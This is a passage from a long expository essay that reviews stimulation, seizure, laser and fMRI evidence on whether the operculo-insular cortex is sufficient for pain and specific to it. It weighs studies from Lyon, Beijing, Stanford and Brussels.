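| Pregenual area 32 (A32p) | 157 | 2 | 1.3% |
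| Rostroventral area 24 (A24rv) | 173 | 1 | 0.6% |
| Subgenual area 32 (A32sg) | 174 | 1 | 0.6% |

The two hospitals' results can both be right. The top two rows cover much of the middle of the cingulate, and together they had 16 painful sites out of 292 (5.5%). That is below Lyon's upper bound for the mid-cingulate, even without the correction for repeated testing. If the true rate were 5.5%, a team that stimulated 35 times would have about a one in seven chance of seeing no pain. The two parts of area 32, at the front, had 3 painful sites out of 331 (0.9%), which is also within Lyon's bound for the anterior cingulate. Another ten pains came from the posterior cingulate (A23v and A23d), which Lyon's counts for the anterior and middle parts do not cover.

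Deng and colleagues also found more painful sites on the left (22) than on the right (8), the opposite of the early Lyon finding in the insula. Their table gives p = 0.011 for this difference, but that would be right only if both sides had the same number of sites, and the left had 696 while the right had 445. Adjusting for this gives p of about 0.16, so there is no good evidence that the side matters.

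A second large series, from Stanford, gives less support to the idea that stimulating the cingulate causes pain. *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization* (Lyu, Allen and colleagues, preprint, August 2026) describes 660 stimulated sites in 63 patients. The sites were in the cingulate and the precuneus, a neighbouring area on the inner face of the parietal lobe. The team used much the same checks against suggestion as in Stanford's insula study.

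About 36% of the Stanford sites produced some change that the patient could report. The preprint sorts these as follows:

- Sensorimotor responses, at 15.6% of sites, were distinct sensations or movements in a particular part of the body.
- Complex responses, at 12.7%, were harder to describe. They included floating in space, feeling detached from oneself, and a sense of foreboding combined with a determination to face whatever was coming.
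- Dizziness or nausea occurred at 3.5% of sites, a spinning sensation at 1.7%, and blurred vision or loss of mental focus at 0.8%.
- The team could not classify the response at the remaining 1.5%.

Pain is not one of these categories, and the main text of the preprint describes no painful response. Some responses could still have hurt, because a stab of pain in the calf would count as a sensorimotor response, and about 103 sites fall in that category. If all 660 sites at Stanford were painless, the upper bound on the rate of pain would be 0.45%, far below the 2.6% in Beijing. At Beijing's rate, about 17 of the 660 sites would have produced pain, or somewhat fewer if the precuneus is less sensitive.

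Weaker stimulation at Stanford is unlikely to explain the gap. The average current there was 5 milliamps in pulses of 0.2 milliseconds, or 1 microcoulomb per pulse. In Beijing, pain occurred at an average of 2.7 milliamps with pulses of 0.3 to 0.5 milliseconds, or 0.8 to 1.4 microcoulombs per pulse. Stanford's pulse trains were shorter, though, averaging 2.5 seconds compared with 5 in Beijing. The Stanford team also discarded contacts that lay even partly outside the grey matter, where current can excite passing fibres. Some of the Beijing pains might have come from such fibres, and others might not have recurred in a second test. The gap would also be explained if Stanford had classed some pains as sensorimotor responses.

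The cingulate pains might also depend on the operculo-insular region, since Lyu and colleagues found that responsive sites had stronger connections to the posterior insula than nearby unresponsive sites did. But a site counts as eliciting pain whatever route the signals take afterwards, so if the knee and calf pains in Beijing were real, the cingulate contains such sites and the operculo-insular region is not the only place where stimulation can evoke pain.

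### Painful seizures in the parietal lobe

Seizures activate the cortex without electrical stimulation, and some are painful. Painful auras are rare overall. Caprara and colleagues cite a study in which 3% of patients with focal epilepsy had them. They are much more common in epilepsy of the parietal lobe, which contains SI. The reviewers describe a series by Salanova and colleagues of 82 patients who had surgery for parietal lobe epilepsy in Montreal between 1929 and 1988. Fifty-two of the patients had auras of bodily sensation, and 13 of those 52 described pain.

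This may not mean that SI or the cortex behind it can produce pain, because the parietal operculum is also part of the parietal lobe, and a seizure that starts elsewhere in the lobe can reach it by spreading a short distance. Caprara and colleagues distinguish where a seizure begins from where it produces symptoms. A discharge can begin in cortex that produces no symptoms and cause a sensation only after it spreads elsewhere. In Montreal, surgeons recorded epileptic spikes from the opercular region in 13 of the 63 patients they tested before removing tissue. These may not be the same 13 patients who had painful auras, but the recordings show that the operculum was often involved.

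The surgeons also stimulated the cortex of 80 of the patients during their operations and reproduced the aura in 44, usually as tingling. More recent recordings from electrodes inside the brain place the source of painful bodily auras in the posterior insula and SII. Parietal-lobe epilepsy is therefore weak evidence that pain can be evoked from a separate site.

However, SI might cause pain during a seizure even if it does not during stimulation, because a seizure can involve several square centimetres of cortex for a minute, while a stimulator excites a small patch for a few seconds. The 2012 survey could not have found signs of this in the most relevant patients, because Mazzola and colleagues excluded people whose seizures were painful. The exclusion makes it harder to attribute the pains they did find to epilepsy, but it also makes the absence of pain responses elsewhere less convincing,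 since it removed the people whose cortex was most likely to provide a counterexample.

### Distress without pain

Stimulation outside the operculo-insular region can make people feel very bad without hurting them. Soulier and colleagues recorded 115 emotional responses, of which 91 were anxiety, 23 fear and one sadness. None was pleasant. The shares of stimulations that produced an emotion were:

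- 3.4% in the anterior cingulate (16 of 464)
- 2.5% in the anterior insula (21 of 842)
- 2.3% in the amygdala (16 of 697)
- 1.3% in the hippocampus (16 of 1,230)
- 0.9% in the posterior insula (3 of 335)
- none in the parietal operculum (0 of 210) or the mid-cingulate (0 of 74)

The areas that produce fear most readily are thus largely different from those that produce somatic pain. Similarly, at Stanford, stimulation caused anxiety only at sites further forward in the insula than those where it caused pain.

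In 55 of the 115 cases, the patient reported no sensation from the internal organs, so the anxiety does not seem to have been a reaction to an unpleasant feeling in the body. In the other 60, the usual sensations were a rising feeling in the stomach, tightness in the throat or chest, and flushing; only three involved abdominal pain. Such anxiety is a form of suffering, and a patient may find it worse than a brief sting. But it is not evidence against the claim that pain comes from the operculo-insular region, because IASP's definition of pain requires an experience like the one that goes with tissue damage, and anxiety alone is not like that. For the same reason, we can infer little about where suffering in general starts from where pain starts.

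### The strongest wording the data support

In the 2012 survey, somatic pain came only from stimulating the operculo-insular region. This doesn't show that the rest of the human cortex can't produce it, since 35 stimulations of the mid-cingulate could easily have missed pain at the rate found in Beijing. A more defensible claim is that, in awake patients with epilepsy, brief weak stimulation causes somatic pain more readily in the operculo-insular region than in any other part of the cortex that clinicians have tested well. Pain from SI is rare or absent at the currents they use. Pain from the cingulate is probably real but uncommon, and it needs confirmation from a team that uses sham trials and counts limb pain separately from headache.

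## Whether activity in the region is enough for pain

The rest of the patient's brain is working during stimulation, so the pain might come from the current's effect at the electrode or from activity it triggers elsewhere in the brain.

### What a pulse of current does to the tissue

According to *Selective recruitment of cortical neurons by electrical stimulation*, a modelling study, the parts of a neuron that respond most readily to an outside current are on the axon, the fibre that carries the neuron's output. They are the initial segment, where the axon leaves the cell body, and the nodes of Ranvier, which are gaps in the fatty sheath around many axons. Both are dense with sodium channels, the pores that open to start a nerve impulse. *Electrical Stimulation Mapping of Brain Function* also names these sites, rather than the cell bodies, as the likely sites of direct activation. Cell bodies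 fire too, but mostly because impulses reach them from axons.

An impulse that starts partway along an axon travels both forward to the cells the axon contacts and back to the axon's own cell body. A stimulator in the posterior insula can therefore activate local neurons, incoming fibres from the thalamus, and fibres that only pass through the region between two other areas.

Whether an axon fires depends on its direction as well as its distance from the electrode, because both affect how the voltage varies along it. Modellers estimate this effect with the activating function. For a long straight axon, the function is proportional to d²V/dx², where V is the voltage just outside the axon and x is the distance along it. If V is constant or changes at a constant rate along the axon, the function is zero and the model predicts no impulse, except perhaps at the ends, however high the voltage.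 If the slope of V changes sharply, as it does close to a contact, an impulse is likely.

The current directly excites only a small volume of tissue. *Ecstatic Epileptic Seizures*, a review of seizures that bring on intense bliss, puts it at around several cubic millimetres, though it says this is hard to estimate. But a five-second train at 50 Hz contains 250 pulses, and each can set off activity well outside that volume. The review concludes that nobody can directly measure whether an effect comes from the stimulated site, a distant area or a whole network.

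In a more familiar example, current in the motor cortex can make a hand twitch, but the signal has to pass through the spinal cord to reach the muscles. According to *Understanding Variable Motor Responses to Direct Electrical Stimulation*, surgeons regard responsive sites as "critical nodes", or gateways into circuits, and the route from stimulus to effect is poorly understood even in the motor cortex. Local firing there can lead to a muscle contraction, a blocked movement or no effect. A painful response to insular stimulation shows that the stimulated axons can affect whatever produces pain, but not how far away it is.

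### Why most stimulations do not hurt

About nine in ten stimulations of the operculo-insular region cause no pain. If activity there were enough for pain, we would have to explain why so many stimulations don't cause it.

The current may be too weak to cause pain at some sites. If so, raising it at those sites should eventually cause pain, and the painful sites in a survey should tend to be the ones that received more current. The Stanford insula data contradict the second prediction, since pain and heat came at a lower median current than other sensations. Clinicians have barely tested the first prediction, because they usually stop raising the current once the patient responds. Weak current probably explains some of the failures towards the front of the region, where the Lyon team found that pain required stronger stimulation, but not most of them.

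Another possibility is that the region contains small patches with different roles, only some of which are involved in pain. If so, stimulating a contact that caused pain once should cause it again, and a contact a few millimetres away should keep producing tingling or warmth at any current the patient will tolerate. The Stanford team found abrupt changes of sensation between neighbouring contacts, which fits this explanation well. The low rate of pain would then mainly reflect how little of the region the pain patches occupy, and activity in one of those patches could still be enough for pain.

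The third explanation is that activity in the region is not enough for pain, which also needs a wider network that a brief, local stimulus seldom recruits. *Ecstatic Epileptic Seizures* makes a similar argument about bliss. Clinicians have stimulated the anterior insula for years but rarely produced an ecstatic state, and the review suggests that such states need a large part of the anterior insula to be active at once, perhaps along with the right mixture of activity and inactivity in connected areas. If pain worked this way, longer or more extensive stimulation should hurt more often. Recordings from other areas should also differ between painful and painless trials, even at the same contact and current. Counts of painful responses can't test this, because they record what patients felt and not how far the activity spread.

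Current can also interrupt what the tissue is doing. *Electrical Stimulation Mapping of Brain Function* contrasts the primary motor cortex, where most stimulation produces an action, with the language areas around the sylvian fissure, where most stimulation blocks speech. Clinicians discover the block only if the patient is using language at the time. A similar block in the operculo-insular region would go unnoticed in a patient who was not in pain. If such a block occurs, stimulating some apparently silent sites while a hot probe is on the patient's hand should dull the pain.

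These explanations can all be partly true. The patch and network explanations are especially hard to separate, because a patch of cortex may differ from its neighbour mainly in where its axons go. If so, both explanations predict a stable map.

### A patient with painful seizures from the posterior insula

Painful seizures provide another test, because electrodes in several areas can record where the activity goes. *Stereo-Electroencephalographic (SEEG) Study of the Insulo-Operculo-Cingulo Nociceptive Network in Painful Epilepsy* (Isnard, Guenot and colleagues, 2008) describes a 22-year-old whose seizures consisted purely of pain. For two months the patient had had several attacks a week, which felt like burning or like flesh tearing on the left side of the body. The extremely intense pain stayed constant for about 15 seconds, then began to pulsate and faded over the next two minutes.

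An MRI scan showed a round lesion two centimetres across beside the right posterior insula. It looked like a cortical dysplasia, a patch of cortex that formed abnormally before birth. The lesion was centred on the claustrum, a thin sheet of grey matter just beneath the insula. The team implanted ten electrodes in the right hemisphere, around the insula and in the parietal area, and captured the seizures in two phases:

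- For about 15 seconds, a fast, low-voltage discharge stayed within the lesion. The pain during this phase was continuous.
- For several dozen seconds after that, large repeated spikes appeared in the lesion, in SII and in the middle of the cingulate. The pain began to pulsate as this phase started.

In the second phase, each spike in SII and the cingulate followed the insular spike by 30 milliseconds, and the delay never varied.

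The Lyon team published a longer report in 2011, apparently on the same patient. Stimulating the posterior insula reproduced the painful seizures, and the insular spikes came about 80 milliseconds before those in the operculum and mid-cingulate cortex. Treating the focus, where the seizures began, relieved the patient of the painful seizures.

In both reports the insular spikes came before the activity in the cingulate, so the cingulate was not setting them off. The reports differ on the delay, which affects how the activity might have spread. Signals take about 28 milliseconds to travel between the insula and the amygdala when clinicians stimulate one and record from the other. A delay of 30 milliseconds could therefore fit a single direct connection. A delay of 80 milliseconds would leave time for several steps, perhaps through the thalamus, or for activity to build up in each area before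 it became large enough to see.

This case is the best evidence that activity in the region might be enough for pain. During the worst 15 seconds, the electrodes showed no seizure activity in the cingulate or even in SII. When the spikes spread, the pain became intermittent and faded. If the pain had depended on epileptic activity throughout the network, it should have grown at that point. But the insular discharge also changed at that moment, so the spread may have been unrelated to the fading.

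A discharge confined to the insula doesn't show that all the relevant activity was confined there. Neurons in other areas could have responded to the discharge with ordinary firing, which doesn't look like a seizure on an EEG trace. Ten electrodes on one side also leave most of the brain unrecorded. Isnard and colleagues attributed the pain to abnormal activation of the whole nociceptive network, but their account of the first phase doesn't demonstrate this, since the discharge had not yet visibly reached the rest of the network.

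The relief after treatment is ambiguous for a similar reason. It shows that the focus drove these attacks, but treatment stops both the activity in the focus and everything that activity set off elsewhere. The attacks would therefore have ended whichever of the two produced the pain.

*Painful Todd's* describes another patient, whose seizures began in the posterior long gyrus of the insula and at the limen, the insula's lower front edge. As before, stimulating the insula reproduced the pain of the seizures, this time with some weakness. This patient's pain also lasted long after each seizure, together with weakness on the left side. This kind of weakness, called Todd's paresis, usually follows seizures in the frontal motor areas and doesn't hurt. The pain could therefore continue without an ongoing seizure. It is unknown whether the insula was still unusually active or another area was sustaining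 the pain, and recordings from both during the painful period would help settle this.

### The first second after a painful stimulus

Seizures and electrical stimulation activate the cortex artificially, whereas a laser pulse on the skin sends signals there by the normal routes. In *Convergence of sensory and limbic noxious input into the anterior insula*, Hélène Bastuji and colleagues (2018) applied brief, painful pulses of laser heat to ten epilepsy patients who each had electrodes in the posterior insula, the anterior insula and the amygdala.

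The posterior insula and the amygdala began to respond at almost the same time, and the anterior insula followed about 30 milliseconds later. The amygdala's response peaked last and lasted longest. The near-simultaneous start of the first two suggests that neither triggered the other, which fits the idea that signals of injury reach them by separate pathways.

The team then measured coherence, which is high when two signals keep a steady timing relationship at a given frequency. They did this for three periods after the stimulus:

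| Pair of areas | 100–400 ms | 400–700 ms | 700–1,000 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior and anterior insula | Coupled | Coupled | Coupled, but less strongly |
| Anterior insula and amygdala | Not significant | Not significant | Coupled |
| Posterior insula and amygdala | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |

Bastuji and colleagues conclude that the anterior insula combines sensory information from the posterior insula with emotional information from the amygdala, and so helps turn nociception in the cortex into the experience of pain. If that is right, the first response in the posterior insula is not yet pain, and activity there is not enough to produce it.

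Their evidence for the direction of the late signals is weaker. The amygdala and anterior insula were coupled at about 8 cycles a second, with the amygdala ahead by 21 degrees of a cycle, or about 8 milliseconds. Because each cycle lasts about 126 milliseconds and then repeats, the recordings would be identical if the insula led by the other 339 degrees, or 118 milliseconds. The team chose the shorter delay because signals between cortical areas usually take less than 20 milliseconds. That is reasonable, but other researchers measured a delay of 28 milliseconds between these two areas, which matches neither figure.

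A more basic limitation is that coherence shows that two areas are active in step, not that either depends on the other. The experiment also used only painful stimuli, and its analysis did not compare pulses that hurt with pulses that didn't. The coupling after 700 milliseconds might be part of feeling pain or part of responding to pain already felt, such as judging how bad it is. To help tell which, patients could press a button the moment a pulse hurts. If they regularly pressed it before 700 milliseconds, the late coupling could not have started the pain.

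The stimulation results also count somewhat against this model. Current in the posterior insula starts the sensory stream without a separate injury signal to the amygdala, and patients still report pain. The Stanford patients reported it without anxiety. The amygdala's own input from the body is therefore probably not needed for at least a brief pain, though it may affect how frightening the pain is. The anterior insula is harder to rule out because it is closely coupled to the posterior insula from the start, and stimulating the posterior insula could easily activate it too.

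### Cingulate sites that need a link to the insula

In a Stanford preprint on the cingulate and precuneus, Lyu and colleagues directly tested whether an area's connections determine what people feel when it is stimulated. In 28 of their 63 patients, they followed the usual 50 Hz trains with single pulses. They gave about 42 at each site, two seconds apart, and recorded the response at the other electrode contacts. A consistent response at a distant contact means that activity can travel there from the stimulated site.

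The team compared each site that had produced a sensation with a silent site no more than 5 millimetres away in the same patient. The short distance matters because areas far apart differ in many ways besides their connections. Sites that produced a simple sensation or movement had strong connections with both the front and the back of the insula. The silent sites nearby were connected at least as well to the front, but much more weakly to the back. Connections with the lateral frontal cortex did not distinguish the two groups.

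Lyu and colleagues conclude that "local neural activation is not sufficient to generate conscious bodily experience". The evidence from the cingulate supports this fairly well. Both sites in each pair were stimulated but only one produced a sensation, even though the current did not differ significantly between responsive and silent sites.

The comparison has limits, though. For the insula as a whole, the difference between responsive and silent sites was modest (p = 0.02) and was based on 486 connections in 15 patients. The result for the posterior insula was statistically far stronger, but many of its connections come from the same few people. The team concentrated on the insula partly because many of their patients had electrodes there, and they say the insula may not be the only pathway involved. They also did not manipulate the connection, so the sites with good links to the posterior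 insula might differ from their neighbours in some other way that matters more.

The sensations were mostly not pain, either. The result concerns bodily experience in general, and extending it to pain is an inference.

Even so, a cingulate site seems to need the posterior insula to produce a bodily sensation. In the group's earlier work, according to the preprint, stimulating the anterior insula evoked strong responses in the cingulate without reliably changing what patients felt. So activity in the cingulate does not seem to be enough by itself, while the posterior insula looks closer to whatever produces the sensation. The sensation may arise in the posterior insula, but the results fit equally well if the posterior insula is just better connected and passes the activity on to areas that the team did not examine.

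The experiment still needs to be done starting from the insula. Researchers could take pairs of neighbouring contacts in the operculo-insular region, one where stimulation causes pain and one where it has no noticeable effect, and map where single pulses from each contact travel. If pulses from the painful contacts consistently reached an area that pulses from the silent ones did not, that area would be a good candidate for one that pain also requires. If both sets of contacts had the same connections, the difference would more likely lie in the local tissue.

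### The seat of pain or a place to start it

The useful question is whether, in an awake person, activity in this region produces pain without any further contribution from particular areas such as the anterior insula or the cingulate. If so, it would be fair to call the region the seat of pain. This doesn't require that a slice of insula in a dish would hurt. The brainstem still has to keep the brain awake, and a patient still needs language and memory to report anything.

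Pain can be started from the operculo-insular region, which is probably an early and important stage in producing it, but the evidence so far does not show that activity there is enough for pain. The patient with the dysplasia provides some support for that stronger claim, because the pain was at its worst while the visible discharge had not left the lesion. However, one patient with abnormal tissue and ten electrodes is not enough to establish it. The evidence against the claim is also indirect, since the laser recordings show coupling without showing that pain depends on it, and the cingulate results are mostly about other sensations.

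An experiment could decide between them. Clinicians would find a contact in the region that reliably causes pain, then stimulate it while temporarily silencing another area that the pain might depend on, for example by cooling it. A second contact that causes only tingling would act as a control. If the pain disappeared but the patient could still feel and report the tingling, activity in the region would not be enough, because the silenced area was contributing something that pain in particular requires. If the pain persisted when clinicians silenced each candidate area separately, and then all of them together, activity in the region would seem much more likely to be enough. But this would mean silencing several healthy areas in someone who came to hospital for epilepsy, which few ethics committees would allow.

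A safer version uses current close to the pain threshold, where stimulating the same contact may hurt on some trials and not on others. The team would record throughout the brain and test which activity predicts whether the patient reports pain. If the response around the electrode were the same on trials with and without pain, and only activity in other areas differed, the local response could not be sufficient for pain. If the local response predicted pain and recordings from elsewhere did not improve the prediction, the seat view would be much better supported, though an unrecorded area could still be responsible.

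## Whether the region is specific to pain

Whether the operculo-insular region is specific to pain matters mainly for the side effects of silencing it. Even if activity there turned out to be enough for pain, the same tissue might also serve other senses, and silencing it to remove pain would then remove other experiences too.

### The idea of a primary pain cortex

Sight, hearing and touch each have a primary cortex, the main entry point to the cortex for signals from that sense. Neurons that respond to a different sense are rare there. In 2012 Luis Garcia-Larrea, a pain researcher in Lyon, took up the idea that pain has one too, in a review titled *The posterior insular-opercular region and the search of a primary cortex for pain*. The case for it relies mainly on four observations:

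- The region receives much of the spinothalamic input. Mouraux and Iannetti (2018), in *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain*, describe work in monkeys in which anatomists traced the route from the spinal cord through the thalamus. Of the projections to the cortex, 40% went to the posterior insula and 30% to SII, compared with 24% to the middle of the cingulate and under 5% to SI.
- It responds early. The insula is among the first areas to react to a painful stimulus, according to Labrakakis (2023), in *The Role of the Insular Cortex in Pain*.
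- It contains a map of the body.
- Stimulating it can cause pain.

All four findings would also be true of a region that served several bodily senses. The spinothalamic pathway carries temperature as well as pain. SI also has a body map, but it mainly handles touch. An early response shows when signals arrive but doesn't show what the brain uses them for. Labrakakis takes the timing as evidence that several areas process the signals in parallel. Stimulation usually causes something other than pain.

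Arthur Craig, whose tracing studies in macaques supplied some of the anatomical evidence, proposed that the upper posterior insula represents the condition of the body, and so gives rise to feelings of temperature, itch, sensual touch, hunger and thirst as well as pain. Bergeron and colleagues describe a PET experiment from 2000 in which Craig's team applied graded cooling and found that activity at the upper edge of the middle and posterior insula tracked how cold the stimulus was. If Craig is right, the region is a primary cortex for several bodily feelings, including pain.

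### Blood flow during long-lasting pain

Most pain experiments use brief stimuli, which startle people as well as hurt them. In *The dorsal posterior insula subserves a fundamental role in human pain*, Segerdahl, Mezue and colleagues (2015) looked instead for brain activity that followed pain as it slowly rose and fell. They put cream containing capsaicin, the compound that makes chillies hot, on the right legs of 17 healthy volunteers and scanned their brains for nearly two hours while the volunteers rated their pain every two and a half minutes. Heating the skin made the pain worse, and a cooling water bottle relieved it (Technology Networks, *'Ouch zone' in the brain identified*).

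The team used arterial spin labelling, in which the scanner magnetically labels the water in blood on its way to the brain, then measures how much of it reaches each part. This gives blood flow in absolute units, so researchers can compare scans taken an hour apart.

Blood flow in the dorsal (upper) posterior insula, on the side opposite the painful leg, rose and fell with the ratings. No other area tracked them significantly, even at a much looser statistical threshold. Segerdahl and colleagues concluded that they had identified "a specific role for the dorsal posterior insula" in pain.

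Davis, Bushnell and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence against pain specificity in the dorsal posterior insula*, objected that the experiment by Segerdahl's team couldn't show that the region is specific to pain. As a control, the team had vibrated volunteers' skin painlessly, but for a much shorter time and in fewer people. The vibration produced little activity anywhere in the brain, although earlier scans had found that vibration strongly activates SI, SII and the adjacent posterior insula. The team also never compared pain with vibration directly. Finding a significant correlation for pain but not for vibration doesn't show that the two correlations differ, particularly with less data on vibration.

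Davis and colleagues also questioned the location of the activity. In one standard atlas, its peak had a 63% chance of being in the parietal operculum and a 31% chance of being in the insula. The difference hardly matters for a test of the two areas together. However, the parietal operculum contains the secondary somatosensory cortex (SII), which has a well-documented role in touch, so a peak there would make it less plausible that the activity is specific to pain.

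Segerdahl, Mezue and colleagues (2015), in *The dorsal posterior insula is not an island in pain*, replied that their critics had misread the methods. The vibration test had 12 participants, not seven, and the scanner collected an image about every 8 seconds, not every 45. They also ran the missing comparison between pain and vibration, using 12 people and 14 minutes of data for each condition. The average intensity was 3 out of 10 in both. In the dorsal posterior insula, blood flow was more closely linked to ratings of pain than to ratings of vibration.

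The new comparison largely answers the statistical objection, but only for vibration. The two sensations were matched for intensity but not necessarily for unpleasantness, and most people would find a mild burn nastier than a buzz. A bigger problem is that the comparison didn't control for temperature. Segerdahl and colleagues controlled the pain partly by heating and cooling the skin, so an area that responded only to heat could have shown the same rise and fall in activity. They had considered painless warmth as a control, but volunteers in their pilot tests soon stopped noticing it. They accept that the area may represent temperature as well.

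A later experiment makes it less likely that the posterior insula was tracking temperature instead of pain. In *Cerebral processing of sharp mechanical pain measured with arterial spin labeling*, researchers applied a painfully sharp stimulus, without heat, for 96 seconds. Blood flow in the posterior insula again correlated with how intense and unpleasant people found the pain. Flow also increased in SI, SII and several other areas.

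The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Segerdahl and colleagues agree that no single area produces pain, writing that there is "no P1 for pain like V1 for vision", where V1 is the primary visual cortex. But they still think the dorsal posterior insula might respond only to harmful stimuli that hurt. To test that, researchers would have to compare its response to pain with its response to painless stimuli that are just as hard to ignore.

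### Painful heat, touch, sound and light

In *Nociceptive Local Field Potentials Recorded from the Human Insula Are Not Specific* (2016), Giulia Liberati and colleagues in Brussels made this kind of comparison with electrodes inside the insula. They recorded from 47 insular contacts in six patients, with 22 of the contacts in the posterior insula. The patients received four kinds of 50-millisecond stimulus, 40 of each per side of the body: a laser pulse that heated the skin of the hand to 62.5°C, a vibration on a fingertip, a loud tone, and a flash from a small light on the hand. The patients found the laser painful, but on average rated all four kinds as equally intense.

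The team measured local field potentials, which are the summed voltages of many neurons near a contact. All four kinds of stimulus produced a large wave with two peaks at the same contacts. The team then used independent component analysis, a statistical method that splits a recording into separate sources. The last column of the table shows how much of each peak came from sources that responded to all four kinds of stimulus.

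| Stimulus | First peak | Second peak | Explained by shared sources (first and second peak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painful heat | 184 ms | 296 ms | 88% and 95% |
| Vibration | 113 ms | 205 ms | 98% and 93% |
| Sound | 89 ms | 161 ms | 95% and 95% |
| Light | 140 ms | 216 ms | 74% and 78% |

The response to the laser was the slowest, as expected, because A-delta fibres conduct more slowly than the fibres for touch. A few of the remaining sources responded to both laser and vibration, and a few only to sound. A source counted as specific if it responded at least twice as strongly to one kind of stimulus as to each of the others. None was specific to painful heat, and any cut-off between 1.5 and 3.5 times gave the same result.

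Liberati and colleagues suggest that these waves mostly reflect the brain detecting and reacting to salient stimuli, those that stand out from their surroundings. This would also explain why another team found no consistent response in the posterior insula to gentle warmth, which is easy to ignore.

The experiment is strong evidence that a large wave in the insula is not a sign of pain, but weaker evidence that none of the tissue there is specific to pain. A field potential combines the activity of many cells, so a few pain neurons scattered among the rest would not show up. The patients also had no electrode contacts in the upper part of the anterior long gyrus, which is part of the upper posterior insula, where stimulation is most likely to hurt. Other researchers had recorded responses to painful stimuli there and found the same shape of wave as elsewhere in the posterior insula, but this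 doesn't show that a tone or a flash would also produce that wave there.

The Brussels group later found that gamma-band oscillations, which are rhythms faster than 40 cycles a second, did distinguish painful heat from other stimuli. They grew stronger 150 to 300 milliseconds after a painful laser pulse, but not after vibrations, sounds or flashes that felt equally intense. The 2016 analysis could not have detected them because the team had filtered out everything above 40 cycles a second.

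Liberati, Algoet and colleagues (2018), in *Habituation of phase-locked local field potentials and gamma-band oscillations*, then tested whether this activity followed what patients felt. They recorded from 41 contacts in six patients and gave laser pulses in sets of three, equally strong and one second apart. Stronger pulses felt more intense and produced more gamma activity. Within a set, however, gamma activity between 40 and 90 cycles a second was weaker after the second and third pulses than after the first, while the patients rated all three about the same.

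Liberati and colleagues conclude that gamma activity in the insula is not a correlate of perceived pain. This is somewhat uncertain, because patients gave ratings only at the end of each set and rated the intensity of the stimulus, not how much it hurt. The comparison again left out painless warmth, so the gamma response might be a sign of heat or of any strong spinothalamic input. Labrakakis cites the response as evidence that the insula is specific to nociception, but without a control for warmth it shows only that the insula distinguishes painful heat from touch, sound and light.

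### People who have never felt pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain because of mutations in SCN9A, the gene for Nav1.7, a sodium channel that pain-sensing nerve fibres need to work normally. They still have a normal sense of touch, so researchers can compare their brain activity with that of people who find the same stimulus painful.

Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues (2016), in *The “pain matrix” in pain-free individuals*, tested two pain-free people and four controls. They pressed a tip 0.2 mm wide against the back of each person's right hand 24 times, for one second each. Both groups rated the strength of the sensation at about 4.5 out of 10. The controls rated the pain at 3.2 on average, while the pain-free pair felt none. Functional MRI still showed activity in both groups across the pain matrix, a set of areas that usually respond to painful stimuli.

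This is good evidence that much of the pain matrix can be active without pain. It is much less informative about the posterior insula, because the team measured the insula as a whole, and responses in the anterior part could have hidden a difference at the back. The team also compared the thalamus, the anterior cingulate and SII, which overlaps with the operculo-insular region. The groups did not differ significantly in SII either (p = 0.93), but with two people in one group and four in the other, only a very large difference would have been significant.

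*Defining the Functional Role of NaV1.7 in Human Nociception* notes that others had criticised how Salomons and colleagues compared the groups. The study used arterial spin labelling with capsaicin and heat, as in the Segerdahl experiment, on one pain-free person. The person reported no pain or unpleasantness and had smaller changes in brain activity than people who can feel pain, but blood flow still increased in several places, including SI and the dorsal anterior cingulate. It would be very useful to repeat the scan in more pain-free people and report results for the posterior insula separately. If flow there rose as much as in the controls, the area could not be specific to pain.

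### Other sensations from the same tissue

Electrical stimulation of the region causes tingling and other painless sensations far more often than pain, which is strong evidence that the region does more than produce pain. Less commonly, current in or near the region makes patients feel that they are spinning, or hear a sound that isn't there.

Labrakakis also lists taste, temperature and signals from the internal organs among the insula's functions. The insula is large, so these functions need not all depend on the part where stimulation hurts. The abrupt changes between neighbouring Stanford contacts suggest that the region is divided into patches. If some patches handle only pain, silencing them could have few side effects, but nobody has yet shown that a patch where current causes pain is inactive when the person feels warmth or touch.

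### Pain-specific neurons and pain-specific patterns

Mouraux and Iannetti distinguish specificity, which is all or nothing, from selectivity, which comes in degrees. A pain-selective neuron fires more for pain than for other things but may respond to both. Nobody can fully prove specificity, because that would mean testing every possible painless situation. Researchers can estimate how likely a person is to be in pain, given that a neuron or area is active:

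P(pain | activity) = P(activity | pain) × P(pain) / P(activity)

Suppose an area is active in 95% of painful moments and 20% of painless ones, and someone is in pain 5% of the time. When the area is active, the chance that this person is in pain is 0.0475 / (0.0475 + 0.19), or 20%. Scans taken only during pain would show the 95% rate but not how often the area is active in painless moments.

The evidence from stimulation makes it very hard to believe the simplest version of the thesis, that every neuron in the region is specific to pain. Recordings from single neurons in monkeys also contradict it. Mouraux and Iannetti describe an experiment at the edge of SII in which 118 of the 123 neurons that responded to stimuli on the body responded to harmless ones. If every neuron were specific to pain, silencing the whole region would affect only pain.

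Some neurons may still be pain-specific. The other five neurons in that experiment responded only to harmful pressure. In a follow-up, 21 of 244 neurons responded to harmful heat, but only one responded exclusively to harmful heat and pressure. About a third of the 21 also responded when the monkey saw something new or threatening approach its skin. Without that visual test, the researchers could easily have mistaken these cells for pain neurons.

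These counts may be too low, because the electrodes could have missed the places where such cells are concentrated. In mice, 28% of the cells imaged in the posterior insula responded to electric shocks to the tail, according to Labrakakis. But a shock is startling as well as painful, so 28% is probably not the share of pain-specific cells. An animal also can't report whether it is in pain, and a neuron that responds only to harmful stimuli may not contribute to the feeling of pain.

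If pain-specific neurons exist, removing pain alone would mean silencing them individually. A surgeon couldn't do this because an electrode or scalpel affects huge numbers of neighbouring cells at once. Software could switch off individual simulated neurons, but someone would first have to identify the right ones by testing whether they also respond to heat, itch, nausea, fright and many other painless states. Even then, silencing them would stop pain only if pain depended on them.

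Pain might instead depend on a pattern of activity across many neurons, none of which is specific to pain. Colour vision works in a similar way. The eye has three types of cone cell, each of which responds to a broad range of light. None is specific to yellow, and the brain identifies yellow, like other colours, by comparing their responses. A neuron in the posterior insula could likewise contribute to burning pain as part of one pattern and to pleasant warmth as part of another.

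Researchers have looked for such patterns with brain scans. Bergeron and colleagues describe one from 2013, based on 114 people, that predicted how much pain a person felt. It included the dorsal posterior insula, SII and several other areas. Mouraux and Iannetti object that the painless conditions in the original tests were milder than the painful ones or did not involve a bodily sensation, so the pattern might indicate any striking sensation in the body. The pattern also did not change with the pain people felt when they deliberately imagined a stimulus as more or less painful than it was.

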